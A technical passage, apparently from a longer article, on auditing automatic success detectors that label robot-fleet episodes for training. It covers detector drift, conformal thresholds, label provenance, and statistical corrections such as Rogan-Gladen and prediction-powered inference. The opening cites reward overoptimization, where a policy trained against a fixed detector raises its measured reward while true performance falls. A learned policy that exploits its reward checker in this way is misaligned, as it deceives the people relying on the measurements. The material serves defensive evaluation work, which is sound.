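A frozen detector makes rounds easier to compare because it rules out new detector weights as a cause of changes in the measured success rate, though new failures or a moved camera can still change it. Freezing also gives the policy a fixed target to optimize against. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result in language models, where true performance improves at first, then often declines as the measured reward keeps rising.

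Resetting the threshold takes little effort and can correct for scores that have all become too high or too low, but it can't separate successes from failures that get the same scores. If correct and collar-down folds score almost alike, a threshold strict enough to halve the number of collar-down folds that pass might also reject half of the correct ones.

Retraining on fresh human labels can teach the detector to recognize a new failure, if the camera shows it. The team should sample the episodes for labeling from everything the policy did, including episodes the detector passed. If people review only the 950 rejected episodes in the right-hand column of the first table, they will find the 450 missed successes but none of the 500 false successes. Retraining on those corrections alone would probably make the detector more lenient.

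Retraining the detector on its own labels needs no people, but it makes common mistakes permanent. Suppose a new detector can recognize collar-down folds but is trained only on the old labels. Those labels wrongly mark 80% of these folds as successes, so the new detector's best prediction for one is a score of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, every collar-down fold now passes. Rare errors disappear in the same way. The old detector rejected 5% of correct folds, and the new one accepts them all.

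The table compares the responses on the same 10,000 episodes: 9,000 correct folds, 625 collar-down folds and 375 dropped or half-folded shirts. It assumes that retraining on human labels lowers the pass rate for collar-down folds from 80% to 8%.

| Response | False successes | Missed successes | False share | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the detector | 500 | 450 | 5.5% | 90.5% |
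| Use a stricter threshold | 250 | 4,500 | 5.3% | 47.5% |
| Retrain on its own labels | 625 | 0 | 6.5% | 96.3% |
| Retrain on human labels | 50 | 450 | 0.6% | 86.0% |

After the detector is retrained on its own labels, it always gives correct and collar-down folds the same label, so training the policy on those labels no longer favors correct folds. This problem would be easy to miss, because the total number of errors falls from 950 to 625 and the new detector's labels closely match the old ones.

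Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model that learns from its own labels, but they cite earlier work in which a language-model judge improved on a benchmark by training on synthetic preferences, so this kind of training isn't always harmful. For a robot fleet, a sensible compromise is to train the detector on its own labels only where an independent sensor or a person confirms them.

Changing the detector also changes the measured success rate, so new rates aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. In the table, the detector with the best labels gives a success rate 4.5 points lower than the frozen detector does for the same policy. Running both detectors on the same episodes shows how much of a change in the measured rate comes from the labels.

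### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a stated limit on one kind of error. To keep the false-positive rate at or below 10%, a team can do the following:

1. Collect 99 failures that people have confirmed and that the detector hasn't trained on.
2. Score them with the detector and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 90th score as the threshold, and pass only episodes that score above it.

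If a new failure comes from the same mix as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any position when all 100 are ranked by score, so it has at most a 10% chance of scoring above the threshold. This holds even for an inaccurate detector, although the threshold may then reject most successes as well.

The necessary assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new failure and the old ones could swap places without changing the probabilities. Training can break this assumption by changing the mix of failures. Suppose 25% of the original failures are collar-down folds, and the threshold passes 40% of those and no other failures. The false-positive rate is then 10%. If collar-down folds later make up 62.5% of failures and the threshold still passes 40% of them, the false-positive rate rises to 25%.

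The detectors in *SAFECAST* and *Foresight* use a version whose threshold changes during the episode. Both teams set the threshold from successful episodes, so it limits false alarms (missed successes, in an auto-labeler) but not how many failures go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues write that the guarantee depends on calibration data that match deployment, and Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their extra episodes don't restore the guarantee when conditions change in arbitrary ways.

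A team could recalibrate the detector in every round, but failures get harder to find as the policy improves. At 90% success, people would have to review about 990 randomly chosen episodes to find 99 failures. Taking failures only from episodes the detector rejected would be quicker, but it would leave out the failures it accepted and make the threshold too low. The team can also reuse older failures if it confirms that they still resemble the new ones.

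### A routine for each round

A team needs two sets of human labels to find out where a problem started. The reference set stays the same and contains successes and known kinds of failure from earlier rounds, with every site represented. The fresh sample comes at random from the new policy's episodes. Before the policy trains on a new round, the team can follow these steps:

1. Run the detector on the reference set and compare the results with those from the previous round.
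2. Have people label the fresh sample without seeing the detector's answers.
3. Calculate the detector's sensitivity, false-positive rate and false share on the fresh sample, and list its errors by site and type of failure.
4. Stop the training run if a result exceeds a limit that the team set in advance.
5. Add some of the fresh labels to the detector's training data and keep the rest for future checks.

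| Reference set | Fresh sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No drift large enough to detect |
| Same | Worse | New failures, new behavior or a changed scene |
| Worse | Worse | A fault in the detector or its software |
| Worse | Same | A retrained detector has forgotten older cases |

If the detector is frozen, its results on the reference set should hardly change. If they change much, someone may have changed the prompt, the frame rate or the image cropping, or a company that hosts the VLM may have updated the model. The reference set can't show how the detector handles failures that first appeared after the team built the set, so the team also needs the fresh sample.

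The detector needs a separate check at each new camera or site before its labels from there enter training. Operators can stage a few successes and each known kind of failure, such as a jammed peg or a collar-down fold. If the detector fails this test, that is a good reason to keep those labels out. Passing isn't enough to let them in, because staged failures may be easier to recognize than natural ones.

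The limits depend on how much error the training method tolerates. A fleet that uses filtered imitation might stop when the false share in the fresh sample exceeds 5%, or when the detector passes more than half of the failures of any known type. No study supports these exact values. Setting the limits before anyone sees the results makes it harder to excuse a bad round.

When a limit is exceeded, the team should also recheck old data. In the shirt example, the false-positive rate becomes alarming only at 90% success, but the detector has passed collar-down folds from the start. The first round contains 800 of these false successes, and the current one contains 500. After retraining the detector, the team can rescore every stored episode and have people review samples of the labels that changed.

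### Withdrawing a faulty detector's labels

Suppose a team discovers that the third version of its detector passes jammed pegs. If the dataset has only one column for success, and later labels have overwritten earlier ones, nobody can tell which episodes that version labeled. The team can avoid this by storing each label as a separate record with:

- the episode, its site and the policy version that produced it;
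- the detector's version, including its prompt, choice of frames and threshold;
- the raw score, the resulting label and the date;
- any human label, stored alongside the automatic one.

Each trained policy also needs a list of the label records it used. The team can then mark the faulty detector version as withdrawn, find every affected episode, and replace its label with one from a person or a new detector. Episodes with neither stay out of training until someone has checked them. The raw scores let the team try a new threshold without processing the videos again, but a new threshold won't help if the detector gives jams and successes similar scores.

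Withdrawing the labels doesn't remove what the models have already learned from them, so the team needs to retrain the value function, recompute the advantages and retrain the policy from a copy that predates the faulty labels. The team should also check whether any later detector trained on those labels.

Deleting old recordings limits which labeling errors a team can correct later. The 96-robot system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses failed episodes only temporarily, which works when operators label the episodes. If a detector labeled them instead, the team would need a separate archive of rejected episodes to recover any successes the detector missed.

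Fleets that train continuously, like AGIBOT's, have no natural break for this routine. A team could instead run the checks after each shift and save a copy of the policy whenever the detector passes. If a later check fails, the team can restore the last saved copy and withdraw only the labels added since then.

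## Auditing labels with a small human sample

An audit sample is a small set of episodes, drawn with known probabilities, that people label to measure and correct errors in the automatic labels. In the running example, the detector marks 65% of 10,000 episodes as successes. A few hundred human labels are enough to estimate the true success rate to within a few percentage points. They are far too few to find most of the 800 false successes in the training data, so correcting the training labels is a separate problem.

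### The procedure

1. Write down what counts as a success, with pictures of borderline cases. For a T-shirt, the rule might be that the collar faces up, the robot finished within 200 seconds and nobody helped it.
2. Divide the episodes into groups, called strata, by task, site and automatic label.
3. Draw episodes at random within each stratum, and record each episode's chance of selection.
4. Show reviewers the recording and the instruction, but not the detector's label or the policy version.
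5. Give about one episode in five to a second reviewer, who doesn't see the first reviewer's answer.
6. Estimate the detector's error rates, correct the success rate, and calculate an interval for each number.
7. Compare the results with limits set before the audit, then accept the labels, withhold those from a bad stratum, or relabel them.

Step 4, hiding the detector's label from the reviewer, matters because a reviewer who has seen "success" will probably agree with it more often, which makes the detector look more accurate than it is. Robot evaluations sometimes use similar blinding. For example, Wan and colleagues describe RoboArena, which ranks policies through double-blind comparisons.

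Watching 300 T-shirt episodes of up to 200 seconds each takes up to 17 hours at normal speed. If reviewers also record the type of each failure, the team can reuse their work when checking for exploitable failures before training.

### Why the sampling probabilities matter

Suppose the team reviews 150 labeled successes and 150 labeled failures. On average, the reviewers will find the following:

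| | Reviewed labeled successes | Reviewed labeled failures |
|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 132 | 13 |
| Truly failed | 18 | 137 |

If the team treats these 300 episodes as a plain random sample, it will calculate a sensitivity of 132/145, or 91%, and a false-positive rate of 18/155, or 12%. The true values are 95% and 20%. The estimates are off because the team reviewed one in 43 labeled successes but one in 23 labeled failures. Counting each reviewed success label 43.3 times and each reviewed failure label 23.3 times brings both estimates close to the true values. In general, each reviewed episode's weight is one divided by its chance of selection.

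Weights can't correct for episodes that had no chance of being selected. A team that reviews only labeled successes can estimate that 12.3% of them are false and about 5,700 are real. But it learns nothing about the 300 successes that were labeled as failures, so it might report a success rate of 57% instead of 60%.

Reviewing only uncertain cases gives a misleading estimate of the overall error rate. Suppose a detector labels 10,000 episodes, and 1,000 of them have scores near the threshold. If it mislabels 400 of those 1,000 and 700 of the other 9,000, a sample of the uncertain cases would give an error rate of about 40%, when the true rate is 11%. The sample would also miss any error the detector makes confidently, such as a high score for a collar-down fold.

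### Correcting the measured success rate

Rogan and Gladen published the oldest of these corrections in 1978. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let s be the true success rate, r the detector's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The detector passes a share r of the successes and a share f of the failures, so the measured rate p is

p = sr + (1 − s)f.

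Solving for s gives

s = (p − f) / (r − f).

The formula often appears with specificity, the share of true failures that the detector rejects, which is 1 − f. In the running example, the specificity is 0.80, so

s = (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60.

However, the team doesn't know r and f exactly. A random audit of 300 episodes contains about 120 failures, and the detector passes about 24 of them. This gives an estimate of 20% for f, with a 95% interval from roughly 13% to 28%. The corrected success rate is 63% if f is 13% and 55% if f is 28%.

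Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that combines all three sources of error:

variance of s ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + s² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)².

Here n is the number of episodes with only an automatic label, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failures and successes in the audit. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. With 9,700 unaudited episodes and an audit of 120 failures and 180 successes, the interval is ±4.8 percentage points. If the team knew r and f exactly, the interval would be ±1.3 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from estimating them with the audit.

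*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction can become very unstable when r − f is small, because the formula divides by that difference. It can also give a negative success rate if the measured rate falls below the estimated f. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, and can use different rates for different parts of the data.

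These formulas also assume that episodes are independent. Fifty episodes from one station with a badly placed camera carry less information than 50 from different stations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in an analysis of peer reviews. It uses a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments make similar points, then corrects the counts with the Rogan-Gladen formula. To get an interval, it resamples whole papers 10,000 times, redrawing the model's sensitivity and specificity and recalculating the result each time. Fleet operators could resample stations or shifts in the same way.

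### Prediction-powered inference

The true success rate equals the average automatic label plus the average difference between the true label and the automatic one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use this identity to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels:

estimated success rate = average automatic label + average of (human label − automatic label) in the audit.

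In the running example, the automatic labels average 0.65 and the difference averages −0.05, which gives a corrected estimate of 0.60. The team doesn't have to estimate r and f separately, but it does need a random audit sample (or the weights described above) and a detector that wasn't trained on the audited episodes. If the team needs the same human labels to train the detector, it can use the cross-fitting method from *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023), which compares each copy of the detector only with labels that copy wasn't trained on.

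The method works because the automatic labels offset some of the sampling error in the audit. Suppose the true success rate is 60%, but 192 of the 300 audited episodes are successes, or 64%. The detector labels 204 of the same episodes as successes, so the human label minus the detector label averages −12/300, or −0.04. The human labels alone would put the success rate at 64%, while the combined estimate is 61%.

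The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(v_diff/m + v_auto/n),

where v_diff is the variance of the differences, v_auto is the variance of the automatic labels, and m is the size of the audit. The detector is wrong on 11% of episodes, so v_diff is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075, while v_auto is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. With m = 300 and n = 9,700, the interval is ±3.8 points. The human labels have a variance of 0.24 and give ±5.5 points on their own.

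If the detector is poor, the differences can vary more than the human labels do, and the correction then makes the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this with a constant, λ, that controls how much the automatic labels count:

estimate = average human label in the audit + λ × (average automatic label outside the audit − average automatic label in the audit).

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the detector. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best value for yes-or-no labels:

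λ = [n/(n + m)] × s(r − p) / (p(1 − p)).

In the running example λ is 0.77, and the interval narrows slightly to ±3.6 points. In practice the team has to estimate λ from the audit.

The next table compares 95% intervals for a random audit of 300 episodes out of 10,000. The last column uses a detector with sensitivity and specificity both equal to 0.77, which matches the best average balanced accuracy in *FailBench*.

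| Method | Running example | 90% success, f = 0.20 | 90% success, f = 0.50 | 60% success, 0.77 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 | ±3.4 | ±3.4 | ±5.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.8 | ±3.8 | ±6.7 | ±9.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.8 | ±2.9 | ±3.5 | ±5.5 |
| Tuned version | ±3.6 | ±2.5 | ±3.0 | ±4.7 |

The tuned version is the most precise in every column. Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. They also proved that, without extra assumptions, no other method can improve on the tuned version for yes-or-no labels.

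The Rogan-Gladen correction can give a worse estimate than the same number of human labels used alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction helps. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even with unlimited automatic labels. They tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and none was accurate enough.

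The main reason to use Rogan-Gladen is that an audit can remain useful after the success rate changes. Suppose a team audits the detector at 60% success, then trains a better policy and measures 87.5% with the same detector. If r and f are unchanged, Rogan-Gladen gives the true rate of (0.875 − 0.20)/0.75 = 90%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old five-point difference and gives 82.5%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. But training can change r and f too, so a fresh audit with the tuned method is safer when a team can do one.

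### Spending the reviews where they help most

Stratifying by automatic label gives much the same benefit as the tuned method. If the team reviews 195 labeled successes and 105 labeled failures, estimates the true success rate in each group, and weights the groups by size, the interval is about ±3.5 points. Stratifying by task and site also helps if success rates or detector errors differ between them. However, 300 reviews spread over 100 tasks is only three per task, which is enough to correct the fleet's average but not the rate for any single task.

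Active sampling gives episodes with doubtful labels a higher chance of review. The team then corrects the automatic average by

(1/N) × sum of (human label − automatic label) / π over the audited episodes,

where N is the total number of episodes and π is each episode's chance of selection. No π can be zero, and very small values make the estimate unstable, because a single error then counts for hundreds of episodes.

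The gain can be smaller than a team might expect. Suppose that 250 of the 400 errors in the 1,000 uncertain episodes are false successes, as are 550 of the 700 errors in the other 9,000. The table shows the interval for different ways of dividing the 300 reviews between the two groups, treated as strata.

| Reviews of uncertain episodes | Reviews of the others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 270 | ±3.7 |
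| 60 | 240 | ±3.5 |
| 150 | 150 | ±4.1 |

Doubling the reviews of uncertain episodes helps slightly. Using half of all reviews on them is worse than sampling each group in proportion to its size, because most of the errors are in the larger group, the episodes the detector is confident about. A team might still want extra reviews of uncertain episodes to improve the detector, as long as it records the probability of selecting each episode.

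### A limit on the savings

In the running example, 300 human labels plus the detector's labels are about as informative under the tuned method as 710 human labels alone. A better statistical method can't raise the 710 much, because it depends on how closely the detector's labels match the truth. With unlimited automatic labels, the required number of human labels is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and automatic labels.

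Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For a robot fleet, applying this result means comparing the share of labels the detector gets right with the policy's success rate.

In the running example, the detector is right on 89% of episodes and the policy succeeds in 60%, so the limit doesn't apply. If the policy improves to 95% and the detector's error rates stay the same, the detector is right on 94.3%, and the limit applies. The 300 human labels are then worth about 440. A detector with the same error rates therefore saves less human work as the policy improves. In experiments with language models, Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings than the limit allows.

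### Uses in robotics

Nobody seems to have published an audit that applies either correction to the success labels a robot fleet trains on. The closest example uses a simulator in place of a detector. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, wanted to estimate how well a policy handles many different objects without testing them all on a real arm. Their method, SureSim, works as follows:

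1. The real robot tries to pick up and place a sample of 60 objects, drawn from about 120, and gets a score between 0 and 1 for each attempt, with partial credit.
2. The same policy attempts the task in simulation with three-dimensional models of those objects.
3. The policy also attempts the task with hundreds of other simulated objects.
4. The average difference between real and simulated scores in the paired tests corrects the simulated average.

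| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained to put a tomato on a plate | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |

In the last test, the simulator didn't help predict which objects the real robot would find difficult. The differences between simulated and real scores varied more than the real scores did, so running more simulations couldn't help. A detector may do better because it observes the actual attempt instead of predicting its outcome. The correlation in the running example is 0.77.

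Paired comparisons can need careful setup. In SureSim, one simulated attempt often didn't match its real counterpart, so Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for both versions of a trial and averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions. Their intervals are valid for any sample size and don't rely on the normal approximation behind the 1.96 in the formulas above.

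Other robot projects have checked their detectors on different recordings from the ones they later judged. Navasardyan and colleagues report that WorldGym measured a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for GPT-4o on labels from an existing robot dataset, then used GPT-4o to judge model-generated videos. Accuracy can differ between the two kinds of video. In GE-Sim 2.0, according to Wan and colleagues, one detector's accuracy differed by eight points between generated and recorded videos. An audit sample should therefore come from the same recordings that the fleet will train on.

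### Rare failures and small counts

An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, works for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which a count at least as low as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which a count at least as high would occur 2.5% of the time. NVIDIA uses these intervals in a blog post about RoboLab, its simulated robot benchmark. A policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts has an interval from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 attempts, the interval is 88.0% to 91.8%.

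If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen labeled successes and find no false ones, the false share could still be as high as about 1%. When a share q of labeled successes is false, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when q is 1.0%. Among 6,500 labeled successes, that would be 65 false ones. If these all show the same kind of failure, training might favor it. To lower this upper limit to 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 labeled successes and find no errors.

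The usual confidence interval for prediction-powered inference can be much too narrow when the audit finds no errors. If the human and automatic labels agree on all 300 audited episodes, the measured variance of the differences is zero, and the interval shrinks to about ±0.9 percentage points. But an error rate of up to 1% could still produce no disagreements in a sample of that size.

Teams can look for rare failures by reviewing suspicious episodes, such as unusually fast ones or those where a force sensor disagrees with the detector. This is more likely to find a jammed peg than random sampling. But the team can't reliably estimate how common jams are from these episodes unless it knows each episode's chance of selection.

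### When reviewers are wrong or disagree

All these corrections assume that human labels are correct. If the true success rate is 60%, and reviewers mistake 5% of failures for successes and 1% of successes for failures, they will measure a success rate of 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 61.4%. A larger audit will only estimate this biased figure more precisely.

Wan and colleagues found that studies often report how well a detector agrees with people but much less often how accurate those people are. They recommend reporting false positives and false negatives separately, the number of human labels used to calculate each, and the agreement between two reviewers.

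Having two reviewers label the same episodes gives a rough estimate of human error. If they disagree on six of 60 episodes and each makes independent mistakes at the same rate e, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.10, which puts e at about 5%, though 60 episodes are too few for a precise estimate. The calculation also misses mistakes that both reviewers make for the same reason. If the collar is out of view, both may label a bad fold as a success, and the detector may agree with them. To catch these errors, someone at the station needs to inspect a random sample of shirts or pegs before the next attempt begins.

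When reviewers disagree, a third person can decide, following a rule the team wrote before the audit. The team should keep the original answers, because frequent disagreement may mean the definition of success is unclear. If one reviewer accepts a slightly crooked collar and the other doesn't, the team needs a definition that covers crooked collars.

Reviewers also need a "can't tell" option. Suppose they label 165 of 300 episodes as successes and 105 as failures, but can't judge the other 30. The success rate in the sample could then be anywhere from 55% to 65%. Leaving out the unclear episodes gives 61%, which is accurate only if they succeed as often as the clear ones. They may well fail more often if, for example, the robot tends to drop objects out of view.

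### Correcting the training data

After the team corrects the success rate to 60%, the dataset still contains the 800 false successes and 300 missed ones. The audit fixes only the labels that people reviewed. If they check 300 labeled successes at random, they will find about 37 false ones, and removing these lowers the share of labeled successes that are false only from 12.3% to 11.8%. Correcting the unreviewed labels requires assumptions about where the other errors are.

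**Reweighting** gives less weight to labels that are less likely to be correct. Giving every labeled success a weight of 0.877, the share that are correct, has no effect on filtered imitation because their relative weights stay the same. Reweighting can help only if the audit shows that some groups of labels are worse than others. Suppose two stations each supply half of the labeled successes, and 5% of the first station's labels and 30% of the second's are false. Weights of 0.95 and 0.70 reduce the overall false share from 17.5% to 15.6%. Leaving out the second station reduces it to 5% but loses all of that station's good episodes.

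**Loss correction** changes the training objective so that random label errors cancel out on average. For a reward of 1 or 0, the corrected reward is

(label − f) / (r − f).

In the running example, an episode labeled a success gets a reward of 1.07, and one labeled a failure gets −0.27. The average reward is then 0.95 × 1.07 − 0.05 × 0.27 ≈ 1 for true successes and 0.20 × 1.07 − 0.80 × 0.27 ≈ 0 for true failures. This applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to each episode, and it makes individual rewards noisier.

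The correction doesn't change which action has the highest average reward if the same r and f apply to every episode. It helps more when error rates differ between tasks or sites, because it puts their rewards on the same scale. It doesn't fix systematic errors. If the detector passes 80% of collar-down folds, their average reward is still 0.8 after the correction, when it should be 0.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their correction from averages to models fitted by minimizing a convex loss, one where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Their guarantee doesn't cover a VLA, because a neural network's loss isn't convex. A correction estimated from a few hundred audited episodes would also be very noisy for a model with billions of parameters.

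**Relabeling high-influence episodes** means having people review the labels that affect the policy most. A team could choose these episodes by adapting CUPID, which estimates how each demonstration changes the policy's chance of success. This assumes that the influence estimates are accurate and that reviewers can see the errors. If 60% of the 300 labeled successes they review are false, removing those lowers the false share from 12.3% to 9.8%. The team still needs a random audit to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset, because this sample is chosen for influence.

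**Confident learning** searches for likely errors by comparing each label with a model's prediction:

1. Use cross-fitting to predict each episode's outcome with a classifier that didn't train on it.
2. Among episodes labeled as failures, calculate the average predicted probability of failure. Do the same for successes.
3. Flag a labeled success if its predicted probability of failure is above the average for labeled failures. Flag labeled failures in the corresponding way.
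4. Remove the flagged episodes or have people review them.

The method assumes that label noise is random and that the classifier can learn the correct pattern despite it. Neither is true for the collar-down folds. Like a detector retrained on its own labels, the classifier learns to predict success for these folds, so it flags few of the errors. It may even flag the 20% of these folds that the detector correctly rejected.

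| Method | Main assumption | Effect on collar-down folds labeled as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The team can identify groups with worse labels | Helps if these folds are concentrated in such a group |
| Loss correction | The estimated error rates apply to every episode in a group | Still highly rewarded |
| Relabeling high-influence episodes | The influence estimates are accurate | Corrects only the ones people review |
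| Confident learning | Errors are random, given the true outcome | Probably leaves most of them in place |

If the audit reveals a systematic error, the best use of further reviews is to search for that error. Suppose collar-down folds are usually quick, and 1,600 fast episodes contain 720 of the 800 false successes. If reviewers check all 1,600 and remove the false successes, the false share falls from 12.3% to 1.4%. When the final image shows the collar clearly, each check might take five seconds, so all 1,600 would take a little over two hours.
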